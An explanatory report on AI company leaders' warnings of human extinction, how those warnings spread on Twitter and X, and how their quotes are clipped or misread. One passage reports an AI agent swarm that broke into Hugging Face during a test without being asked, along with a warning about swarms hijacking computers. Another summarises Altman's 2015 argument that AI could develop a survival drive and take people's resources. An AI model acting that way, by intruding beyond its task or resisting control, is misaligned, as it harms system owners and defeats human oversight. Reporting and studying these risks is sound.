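# AI leaders' warnings of human extinction: how they spread online and what the public makes of them

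## What have AI company leaders said about human extinction?

Since 2014, several of the people who run the leading artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that AI could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Elon Musk said so before he had his own AI company. Sam Altman wrote it months before he co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In 2023, the heads of three rival companies signed a one-sentence statement about the danger. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down, and his best-known competitors had publicly agreed by that evening. Other executives think the danger is remote or that talking about it is harmful.

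A frontier AI company is one that builds the most capable AI models of its day. The four that matter most here are OpenAI, which Altman runs; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and now chairs; and Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, which makes Grok.

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* quotes this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the best-known book on the subject. Superintelligence would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which The Washington Times (2025) describes as AI that performs at least as well as people do.

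Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Extinction risk covers only the first. If people survived but AI systems permanently ran the world, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. Speakers often use the two terms interchangeably.

When AI company leaders give probabilities, their meaning varies even more. Such a number is informally called p(doom), which Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes a doomsday. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. So two people who both say 20% may be talking about different events.

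### Musk and Altman, 2014 and 2015

On 2 August 2014 Musk, then chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he took questions at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference for the centenary of its aeronautics department, and his answer on AI became the most quoted of the early warnings. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported it as a warning "in no uncertain terms", but the fuller quotation in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) is more tentative. Musk said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI, and that he was "increasingly inclined to think" governments should oversee it, perhaps internationally. He then compared AI to summoning a demon, and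 said "It doesn't work out" for the man with the pentagram and the holy water who is sure he can control it.

He had already invested in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build a brain-like computer. That June he had told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on AI because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome.

Altman's first long statement was a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (February 2015), written when he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. He headed one section "why you should fear machine intelligence" and called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

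The post also gives a reason for the danger, and most later warnings about loss of control rest on something like it. Developers usually give a program something to optimise, which Altman called a fitness function, and programs often reach their target in ways nobody predicted. Even if a very capable machine had a goal unrelated to people, he argued, it could probably use resources that people are currently using, because most goals could. Staying in existence is also useful for many goals, so a drive to survive could appear without anyone putting it there. Such a machine might then wipe people out with no ill will, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Altman found it hard to hold strong opinions about whether machine intelligence was ten years away or a hundred, but he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that it would be dangerous and then put it safely in the far future.

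At a conference that June, he joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Several altered versions of the remark now circulate.

In December 2015 Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory meant to develop AI safely. Musk left its board in 2018.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Two public texts followed within weeks of each other. People often confuse them, though their requests and signatories differ.

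The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first letter on 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Musk, who by then also owned Twitter, signed it, and he announced xAI that July. Altman and Amodei did not sign, and no laboratory paused. Amodei has since argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

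The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published the second text on 30 May 2023. In its single sentence, the signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed as heads of their companies, together with academic researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI.

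This is the plainest statement on extinction that the leaders have made together, but it commits them to little. It includes no probability or date, and nobody who signed it promised to stop or slow anything. It does show that the heads of three frontier AI companies were willing to sign a sentence linking their own product to extinction.

Eight days earlier, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had written on the company's website that it was conceivable that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They also wrote that superintelligence would be more powerful, for good and ill, than other technologies humanity had faced.

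### The percentages

Scribner reports that Musk has given a p(doom) of around 20% and that Amodei has estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%.

Amodei gave his range on a podcast, the *Logan Bartlett Show*, in October 2023. It was for the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether through people misusing AI or AI acting by itself, which is much broader than extinction. Musk's figure was for the end of humanity. At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in March 2024, he said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10% or 20%, and added that good outcomes were still more likely than bad ones.

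Neither man has published a calculation behind his number, and probably no one could. Hinton gave 10% to 20% again in August 2026 and told CNN in the same interview that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". The figures are best read as a sign of how worried the speaker is, since no one else has a way to check them.

### From warnings to a call for slower development, 2026

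Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) described it as a warning about imminent risks that was more valuable for its remedies. Amodei asked readers to picture "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. In a passage that Quartz quotes, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it.

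In July, employees across the industry published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of AI advancing faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They did not ask for a slowdown now, and the statement does not mention extinction.

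Most signatories were staff, but some were very senior. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The statement's page listed 1,171 signatures in late July, which is the source of the "over 1,100" figure. Later reports give about 1,400.

The warnings became more urgent in early September. Altman told the news site Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution". He said OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling where necessary, but he believed broader interventions were needed.

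Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also quotes two colleagues who backed him up. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to want and do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Coxon also claimed that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, the public statements collected here understate their fear, but outsiders have no way to check what he heard.

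Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

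That would be a catastrophe short of extinction, which matters for anyone who cites the essay as an extinction warning. Amodei did say, however, that the damage could keep growing if AI became more powerful without safeguards.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
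2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

He wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by the length of US companies' lead over rivals in authoritarian countries, chiefly China.

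The endorsements came the same day (the times here are from Berkowitz). At about 11 a.m. Musk, who had spent years competing with both Anthropic and OpenAI, linked to the essay on X and wrote "Dario is right". According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), he then repeated that AGI was a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons, which is close to what he had tweeted twelve years before. Altman posted at 12:30 p.m.: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In the full post, reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Hassabis, by now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the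 details needed working through.

The three men agreed to different amounts. Altman took on the first of Amodei's steps. Hassabis backed the direction and kept his options open on the rest, and Musk's three words contain no commitment of any kind. (Berkowitz wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which overlooks the pause letter of 2023.)

### Executives who disagree

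Some AI company leaders have disagreed with these warnings from the start. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In his view, the problem might arise one day, but worrying about it didn't help anyone working at the time. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live broadcast in July 2017 that people who drum up doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible".

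Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI models run on, objects to warning about human extinction. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he said that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world.

Yann LeCun has been the most persistent skeptic. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when the one-sentence statement came out in 2023, and said that AI researchers' usual reaction to prophecies of doom was "face palming". Scribner reports that LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, considers any figure for p(doom) a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". At Meta, however, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI division, signed the July 2026 statement and commented that AI "is progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for".

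## How did extinction become part of the public image of AI?

Extinction became a common theme in online talk about AI risk around the end of 2014, without any accident to prompt it. Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon that October, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Two researchers who later studied Twitter data from the period concluded that public statements by prominent people had caused the change. To explain how, they used ideas that social scientists had developed to study nuclear accidents and toxic waste.

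### The social amplification of risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why some hazards that specialists consider minor cause enormous public concern. One of their examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, led to stricter regulation and turned more people against nuclear power. Conversely, few people worry about indoor radon or driving without a seat belt, though both are well-documented dangers.

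The process has four steps:

1. People receive a signal that a danger exists. Some experience it directly, but for many risks they have only what others tell them.
2. People and institutions relay the signal. Kasperson and colleagues call them "amplification stations", and they include scientists, public agencies, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends. Each one passes on only part of what it received, makes it stronger or weaker, and may add something of its own.
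3. The public responds. People interpret the message using rules of thumb, their values and the views of those around them, and they consider whether the event is a sign of worse to come. Then they either put up with the risk or do something about it.
4. The response has secondary effects, such as lost sales, political pressure, new regulation or distrust of institutions. Other people notice these and react in turn. When Switzerland ordered the burning of 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French cheesemakers celebrated, until worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter.

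A risk can seem greater when people hear a lot about it, when the facts are disputed, when it is presented dramatically, or when it is described with words or images that have strong associations, such as a mushroom cloud. When experts argue in public, people tend to doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and those who already feared it will probably fear it more. If that holds for AI, the rebuttals by LeCun and Huang may have done little to calm anyone.

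How people respond to a warning also depends on who gives it. Kasperson and colleagues expected people to listen more readily to a group of Nobel laureates than to the nuclear industry's press office. Executives who warn about their own product don't fit either type. The closest case in the 1988 paper is an official's resignation "in conscience", which people may take as a sign that the managers are hiding the risks.

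These ideas have limits, as some of their originators accept. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, describe them as a framework for organising evidence, not a theory that predicts what the public will do. Some critics think the framework is useful only after the fact. Others object to the word "amplification" because it suggests that a risk has a correct level which the media then exaggerate. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* raises the related problem that it is unclear whether the coverage or the risk itself is being amplified.

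This objection matters more for AI than for Three Mile Island. An engineer can estimate the deaths from a radiation leak and compare them with the public reaction, but there is no agreed estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The framework can therefore help describe how the warnings spread, but it can't show that people became more worried than they should be.

### Twitter from 2007 to 2018

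Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, applied the framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They looked for when a significant association between AI and risk appeared, separated existential risk from other kinds, and asked what had set off the change. They used Bostrom's description of existential risks as events that threaten to cause the extinction of intelligent life from Earth, so their category is close to what this report calls extinction risk.

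Neri and Cozman found that the image of AI as a risk was mostly one of existential risk, which became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. There were other worries. For example, some feminists and some religious conservatives objected to sex robots, for different reasons. Neri and Cozman called the experts who spoke publicly about extinction "the real movers of the risk perception of AI so far".

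In 1988 a "risk event" meant something like an accident, a leak or a report that people had been exposed to a chemical. Later writers define the term more broadly, and *Media amplification under the floodlight* counts the emergence of a new hazard or threat as a signal. AI is an unusual case because the signal was mostly people saying that a disaster could happen.

The study also covers secondary effects, which Neri and Cozman note can be good or neutral, such as the founding of new companies and institutes or a White House policy initiative. OpenAI, which Altman and Musk helped found a year after the "demon" remark, fits the first description.

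The evidence on timing is stronger than the evidence on causes. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that reconstructing how the perception spread would take a network analysis of who repeated whom, which they left to a further study. Bostrom's book came out in the same year, Musk recommended it that August, and newspapers were already covering AI more. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017) summarises a study of *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016, which found that discussion of AI rose sharply from 2009. The articles were more optimistic than pessimistic overall, but fears of losing control of AI had grown in recent years. Musk and Hawking therefore probably sped up a trend that had already started, and the Twitter data can't separate their effects.

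In October 2015, Hawking answered questions about AI on Reddit. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reported the same day that the answers were all over the world's news, including *Time*, *The Independent* and the *Huffington Post*. Tegmark was writing on the website of the Future of Life Institute, where Hawking sat on the scientific advisory board, so a campaign group was spreading the answers along with the press. The first question came from a teacher of AI who complained of always having "The Terminator Conversation" with students and thought the media had overblown the dangers.

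### Fame and expertise

Neri and Cozman describe the people who drove the change as experts. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, covers 2014 to 2018 and calls them "prestigious commentators", meaning intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs with undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos uses a chronology of those years and research on what makes someone an expert to trace how the commentators' warnings shaped the view of AI as an existential threat. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos argues that the meaning of such terms is flexible and depends on which social groups use them.

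Kasperson and colleagues had already observed that a prestigious source can make up for a thin message, at least in the short run. That description suits 2014, when Hawking, a cosmologist, and Musk, who ran a carmaker and a rocket company, warned about AI. This doesn't make the message wrong, and some specialists were saying similar things, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI.

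By May 2023 the objection had lost much of its force, because Hinton and Bengio had signed the one-sentence statement and nobody could say that they didn't know the field. But famous researchers are not necessarily typical. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The public may well have assumed that the most alarmed researchers spoke for the whole profession.

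### What other people were posting

In February 2017, during the period Neri and Cozman studied, most posts about AI were positive. Manikonda and Kambhampati compared about 200,000 tweets by 33,000 users of hashtags such as #ai or #machinelearning with tweets from 9,851 accounts whose profiles suggested expertise in AI. Using software that counts emotional words, they found more positive than negative language in both groups. The largest topic among the general users was the effect of automation on the future (37% of tweets). The experts wrote most about the technical side of building AI systems (25%).

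This is compatible with Neri and Cozman's result. They asked which danger people had in mind when they connected AI with risk, whereas Manikonda and Kambhampati looked at everything under the hashtags. Extinction can dominate talk about the risks of AI and still be a small part of talk about AI. (The general users weren't a cross-section of the public either. The most common occupations in their profiles were manager, entrepreneur and consultant.)

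Manikonda and Kambhampati also reported that experts were more negative than general users, but the experts may simply have used more emotional language. They scored higher for both negative words (0.60 against 0.25) and positive words (3.25 against 0.82), and used more than five positive words for each negative one, compared with about three for general users. The version published in 2018, also called *Tweeting AI*, again found the lay public more positive than the experts, and found women more positive than men about the effects of AI.

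Whether experts' posts were more likely than general users' to be retweeted depended on how the study defined an expert. An earlier version (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017) used a list of 30 "AI influencers" compiled by IBM that included Musk. Only 35% of the influencers' posts got at least one retweet, compared with 63% of general users' posts. In the later version, which counted the 9,851 accounts as experts, the figures were 72% for experts and 69% for general users.

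In the earlier version, the influencers' posts averaged about 40 retweets, twice as many as the general users' posts, although more than half of the influencers' posts got none. A few spread very widely, one of them with 31,297 retweets. This pattern is consistent with a small number of remarks by famous people accounting for most of the retweets. The figures are uncertain, however, because the general users' average fell from 19 retweets to 1.5 between the two versions, even though both describe tweets from February 2017.

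### After ChatGPT

In *Exploring the dynamics of interaction about generative artificial intelligence*, Hara, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied what experts and the public said to each other on X from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 23 June 2023. Their sample contained 50,487 posts by 15,291 experts and 36,315 replies by 26,878 other users. They counted anyone with "scientist", "researcher" or "professor" in their profile as an expert, and more of these experts worked in law (17.9%) than in AI science (15%).

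Those months include both the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, but the experts' leading topics were AI in education, the general use of AI tools and coding, while the replies were mostly about AI models, education and questions. However, the researchers had searched for product names, such as ChatGPT and DALL-E, so someone who wrote about extinction without naming a product would not be in the sample.

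To find out who gets engagement, they coded 99 expert posts and 901 replies by the writer's role. Experts who helped people or passed judgement on something got more likes and reposts, while those who corrected errors got fewer likes. Among members of the public, however, replies that corrected errors or brought in outside information did well. The analysis did not account for writers' follower counts, and 99 posts is a small sample, so the evidence about experts is weak. Still, it suggests that specialists who correct exaggerated warnings may get few likes for doing so.

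By late 2023 the AI industry itself was playing an important part in spreading warnings of extinction. In *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) collected posts from X and LinkedIn about the five days in November 2023 in which OpenAI fired and rehired Altman. One of the dominant themes they identified was longtermism, a view that gives great weight to humanity's distant future, although the event was a dispute over who should run a company. They argue that talk of future dangers lets the industry turn attention away from present criticism, but this is their interpretation of the posts, since counting themes can't establish a motive.

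Ordinary users relay warnings too. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes people who tell others to "see what others are saying" and who combine separate worries about chatbots into one account of social breakdown.

### Posts and beliefs

Studies like these can show when a change happened, which topics people discussed and whom they repeated, but not whether anyone changed their mind. People share warnings to mock or dispute them, and someone who reads a hundred posts about extinction may believe none of them. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues found the same gap across research on the framework, where researchers have put more effort into measuring media coverage than into working out how it influences people.

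*Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) combined questionnaires from 2018 and 2021 with about 7.5 million tweets to compare survey answers with what people posted. It covered privacy, cybersecurity and trust in government, but not extinction.

Most of this research also comes from a single platform. Researchers cannot access private messages and have only begun to study video platforms. *Four out of every ten social media posts contain misinformation* (Mendes, 2026) reports a first analysis by University of São Paulo researchers of 5,000 Instagram and TikTok posts about generative AI. A warning could therefore spread widely on TikTok and barely appear in the studies described here.

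### Do statements still matter more than incidents?

The studies of 2007 to 2018 describe a time when people who feared AI had few real failures to point to, which is no longer true. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, found that members had shifted their attention from theoretical possibilities to demonstrable dangers, while remaining concerned about existential risk.

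Prominent speakers still shape how the public sees the risk, even now that there are real incidents to report. The break-in at Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei that AI development should slow down. But no one died, and readers need someone to explain how a break-in at a software company is connected to human extinction. The surge of attention in September 2026 began with Coxon's resignation post, the kind of event that Kasperson and colleagues had listed in 1988. According to Fortune (2026), Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours.

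So Neri and Cozman's finding probably still holds in a weaker form: prominent people and insiders still bring extinction to the public's attention, but now they have incidents to cite. Repeating the study with data up to 2026 could test this by checking whether talk of extinction rises after an incident or only after someone famous comments on it. That would be hard because Twitter no longer runs the service that let academics search its whole archive. A University of Warwick team used the service to study other disputes about AI, and reported in Shaping AI's *Twitter analysis of selected AI controversies* (2023) that it was due to end after Musk bought the company.

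## What happens to a warning when it is clipped, shortened or turned into a joke?

People who pass on a warning usually shorten it. They may leave out the date, the question the speaker was answering, the words that made the claim less certain, or the second half of the sentence. This is called decontextualisation, and it is harder to spot than a made-up quote because the speaker really said most of the remaining words.

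### Altman's joke about the end of the world

Altman made his most repeated remark about AI on 4 June 2015, when Mike Curtis, Airbnb's head of engineering, interviewed him on stage at the company's Open Air conference. Weinberger (2015) reported it for Business Insider the same day in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*. Altman was running Y Combinator at the time, and OpenAI was founded six months later.

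TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* has the fullest wording of Altman's remark. He said he thought AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there will be great companies created with serious machine learning". Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* gives the same words beside an embedded video. This wording is untidy, like live speech, so it is probably closer to what he said than Weinberger's version, which has no "I think" or "sort of" and ends at "great companies".

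With "sort of" missing, Altman's sentence can pass for a prediction. The piled-up qualifiers are part of the joke, because someone making a real forecast would say "probably" or "most likely", not both, and the world can't "sort of" end. *Sam Altman quote about AI* (2024), a post on a quotations blog, also drops "probably" and introduces Altman as the chief executive of OpenAI. A reader would think he was predicting what his own product, ChatGPT, would do.

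Tom's Guide describes posts that quote only the first half of Altman's remark. Without the punchline, it sounds like a confession. The posts also leave out that he was talking about business. Weinberger listed the remark as Altman's view of the growing AI market.

Leaving out the date can make an old remark look like evidence of a current view. Shin (2023) opened *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* with the remark as something Altman "once said", and added that it was at least partly in jest. But the article was about Altman's growing alarm in 2023, and a joke from eight years earlier is not evidence of that.

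Translation can change the meaning too. The headline of Linternaute's *L'IA mènera probablement à la fin du monde* (2026) ends "mais nous aurons eu de grandes entreprises" ("but we will have had great companies"). Altman said in English that the companies would come in the meantime, but the French makes them sound like a consolation for the end of the world, as if he thought it a fair trade. The article tries to correct people who take the quotation literally, telling them that OpenAI was just beginning its work. It wrongly dates the remark to just after OpenAI's founding.

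### Was he only joking?

Tom's Guide is right that the full quotation "wasn't a forecast", but wrong that context takes most of the fear out of it, because the context includes what else Altman said and wrote that year.

A little over three months before the conference, he had published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, an essay on why people should fear superhuman AI. Two of its passages discuss extinction without joking about it. In one, he asked how humanity could survive the development of such AI and answered, "It may not be possible." In the other, he discussed the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of alien civilisations. One of his favourite explanations was that biological life always ends up building machine intelligence, which then wipes it out.

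Altman also spoke seriously in parts of the Airbnb interview. Weinberger reports him saying that if he were Barack Obama he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Two days later the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that later organised the pause letter, published the joke and the $100 billion remark together on its website. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, treated both as evidence of real concern and wrote that Altman "didn't pull any punches". So some people took the joke seriously from the start, when its date and setting were still known.

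The essay doesn't support the literal wording either. Calling something "probably the greatest threat" to humanity ranks it above other threats, but it could still be unlikely. The fairest reading is that in 2015 Altman seriously believed AI could kill everyone, and that his joke exaggerated how sure he was.

Something similar happened to his remark of January 2023 that AI could mean "lights-out for all of us". Fortune (2023) printed it with a sentence that is usually left out, in which he called the good case "just so unbelievably good that you sound like a crazy person". Fortune quotes him as calling lights-out the "worst case". Shin, quoting what appears to be the same event, has "bad case", and goes on to quote him saying that he was more worried about accidental misuse in the short term. "The bad case" sounds like one of only two possibilities, whereas a worst case is the far end of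 a range, which someone can describe without thinking it likely.

### Musk's 20%

The best-known version of Musk's estimate is that there is "only" a 20% chance of annihilation. He said it on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a popular American podcast, on 28 February 2025. According to Sportskeeda, Rogan had asked whether AI could help with engineering problems such as heat shields and whether there was "potential for a net benefit". Musk said there was, and put the chance of a good outcome at 80%, which left the 20%. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* also quotes the line "I think the most likely outcome is awesome" from the transcript.

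"Annihilation" normally means that everyone dies, and one of the bad outcomes Musk described was an AI that kills all humans to make sure nobody is ever misgendered. Another was an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that oppresses people and executes offenders. Most people might survive that, which would make it an existential catastrophe but not extinction. Musk predicted AI smarter than all humans combined by around 2029 or 2030, but he gave no date for the annihilation.

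Musk had been using similar numbers for almost a year, but for different events. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he said he probably agreed with Hinton's 10% or 20% chance that AI would end humanity. When a video of that answer spread on X, he replied that outcomes ranged from terrible to great and that great was more likely, as Benzinga (2024) reported. That September, he gave an 80% chance of prosperity and a 20% chance of annihilation on the *All-In* podcast, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024). A month later, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he said there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", a vaguer phrase that also covers many outcomes in which people survive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, put that phrase in the headline.

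Repeating a number can also make it seem to have a deadline. In 2026, NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* put Musk's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity next to his newer prediction that AI would be in charge of the world by 2036. The date was for losing control, which Musk seems to consider far more likely than extinction, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that he expects a one-in-five chance of extinction by 2036.

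### Amodei's 25%

Amodei's figure became an extinction estimate mostly because other people defined it as one. His 2023 range of 10% to 25% covered any catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including one caused by people misusing AI. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and then reported Amodei's range as his p(doom). That definition excludes a war or an epidemic that people start with AI's help, which his range included.

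On 17 September, Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked Amodei for his p(doom) on stage at the company's AI summit in Washington. "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios's *Amodei on AI* (2025). He then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", but did not say what would count as going badly, or by when. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* also quotes him giving a 75% chance that things go "really, really well".

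These two numbers add up to 100%, as Musk's 80% and 20% do, which leaves no room for a merely disappointing future. Musk said outright that he didn't expect anything in the middle. Amodei may have been speaking loosely, but taken literally, his 25% covers every outcome short of very good, and extinction could be a small part of it. The 25% might also include other problems he raised in the same conversation. Axios (2025) reported that he talked about AI displacing workers and about American chip sales to China, which he thought could be a disastrous national security decision.

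The answer's possible meanings narrowed as it spread. Axios said in its post on X that VandeHei had asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". It explained p(doom) in its article as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Windows Central then wrote of "a 25 percent chance of AI dooming us all".

By 2026 writers were treating the numbers as measurements of the same thing. In a March column about why Americans distrust AI, The Blaze listed Musk's 20%, Amodei's 25% and Hinton's 10% to 20% one after another. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) defended the ten-year extinction estimate of Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, by pointing out that influential people had been saying the same for years, and cited the same three men. They had indeed all expressed serious worry. But Musk's and Amodei's figures had no ten-year limit, and Amodei's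 wasn't a figure for everyone dying. (The article does go on to warn that "doom" is a catch-all.)

It is also unclear from any of the quoted answers what the person was assuming, so even two people who mean extinction by "doom" may be answering different questions. The chance that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence must be at least as high as the chance that someone builds it and everyone then dies, and could be much higher. An estimate could differ, too, depending on whether the person assumed that companies would carry on as they are or allowed for new laws.

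### The "scared" clips of July 2025

In July 2025 Altman talked for an hour and a half with the comedian Theo Von on the podcast *This Past Weekend*. Clips and posts soon spread the claim that he "got scared" while testing GPT-5, OpenAI's next model. In the interview, he described giving the model a question he had received by email and didn't fully understand. He said it answered perfectly and he felt useless by comparison. He was uncomfortable about being outdone by the model, not afraid of what it would do, and the story had nothing to do with extinction.

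Fortune's headline, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, is much gloomier than the conversation it describes (Lichtenberg, 2025). The person who talks about being scared is Von, who said he sometimes got scared to use AI because he didn't know who would end up with his personal information. Altman agreed with most of Von's doubts but was hopeful about the long run. He expected people to go on feeling like "the main characters" even in a world where AI does much of what humans used to do. Lichtenberg notes that neither man brought up the warnings that AI could endanger human life.

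Fortune's account can't prove that Altman never said "scared", since it covers ninety minutes in a few hundred words and Fortune used generative AI for the first draft. He had used the word in March 2023, when he told ABC News that people should be happy that "we are a little bit scared of this". (Shin wrongly placed this line at a Senate hearing.) The clips may have been so easy to believe because they resembled something he really had said.

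### p(doom) as a badge

The term p(doom) began as an inside joke among AI researchers. Part of the humour was in applying "p", the standard notation for a probability, to the end of the world. The term spread widely in 2023, and by 2025 interviewers were asking executives for their estimates. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He expected people to work harder to prevent a catastrophe as the risk rose. Axios reported that Fridman's own estimate was about 10%.

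Listeners take a number like this as a sign of which side someone is on. The clearest case is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. Scribner gives his p(doom) as 99.99%, while Windows Central gives 99.999999%. Readers take both figures to mean that he thinks people can't control a superintelligence and shouldn't build one, even though the first literally leaves humanity one chance in 10,000 and the second one in 100 million.

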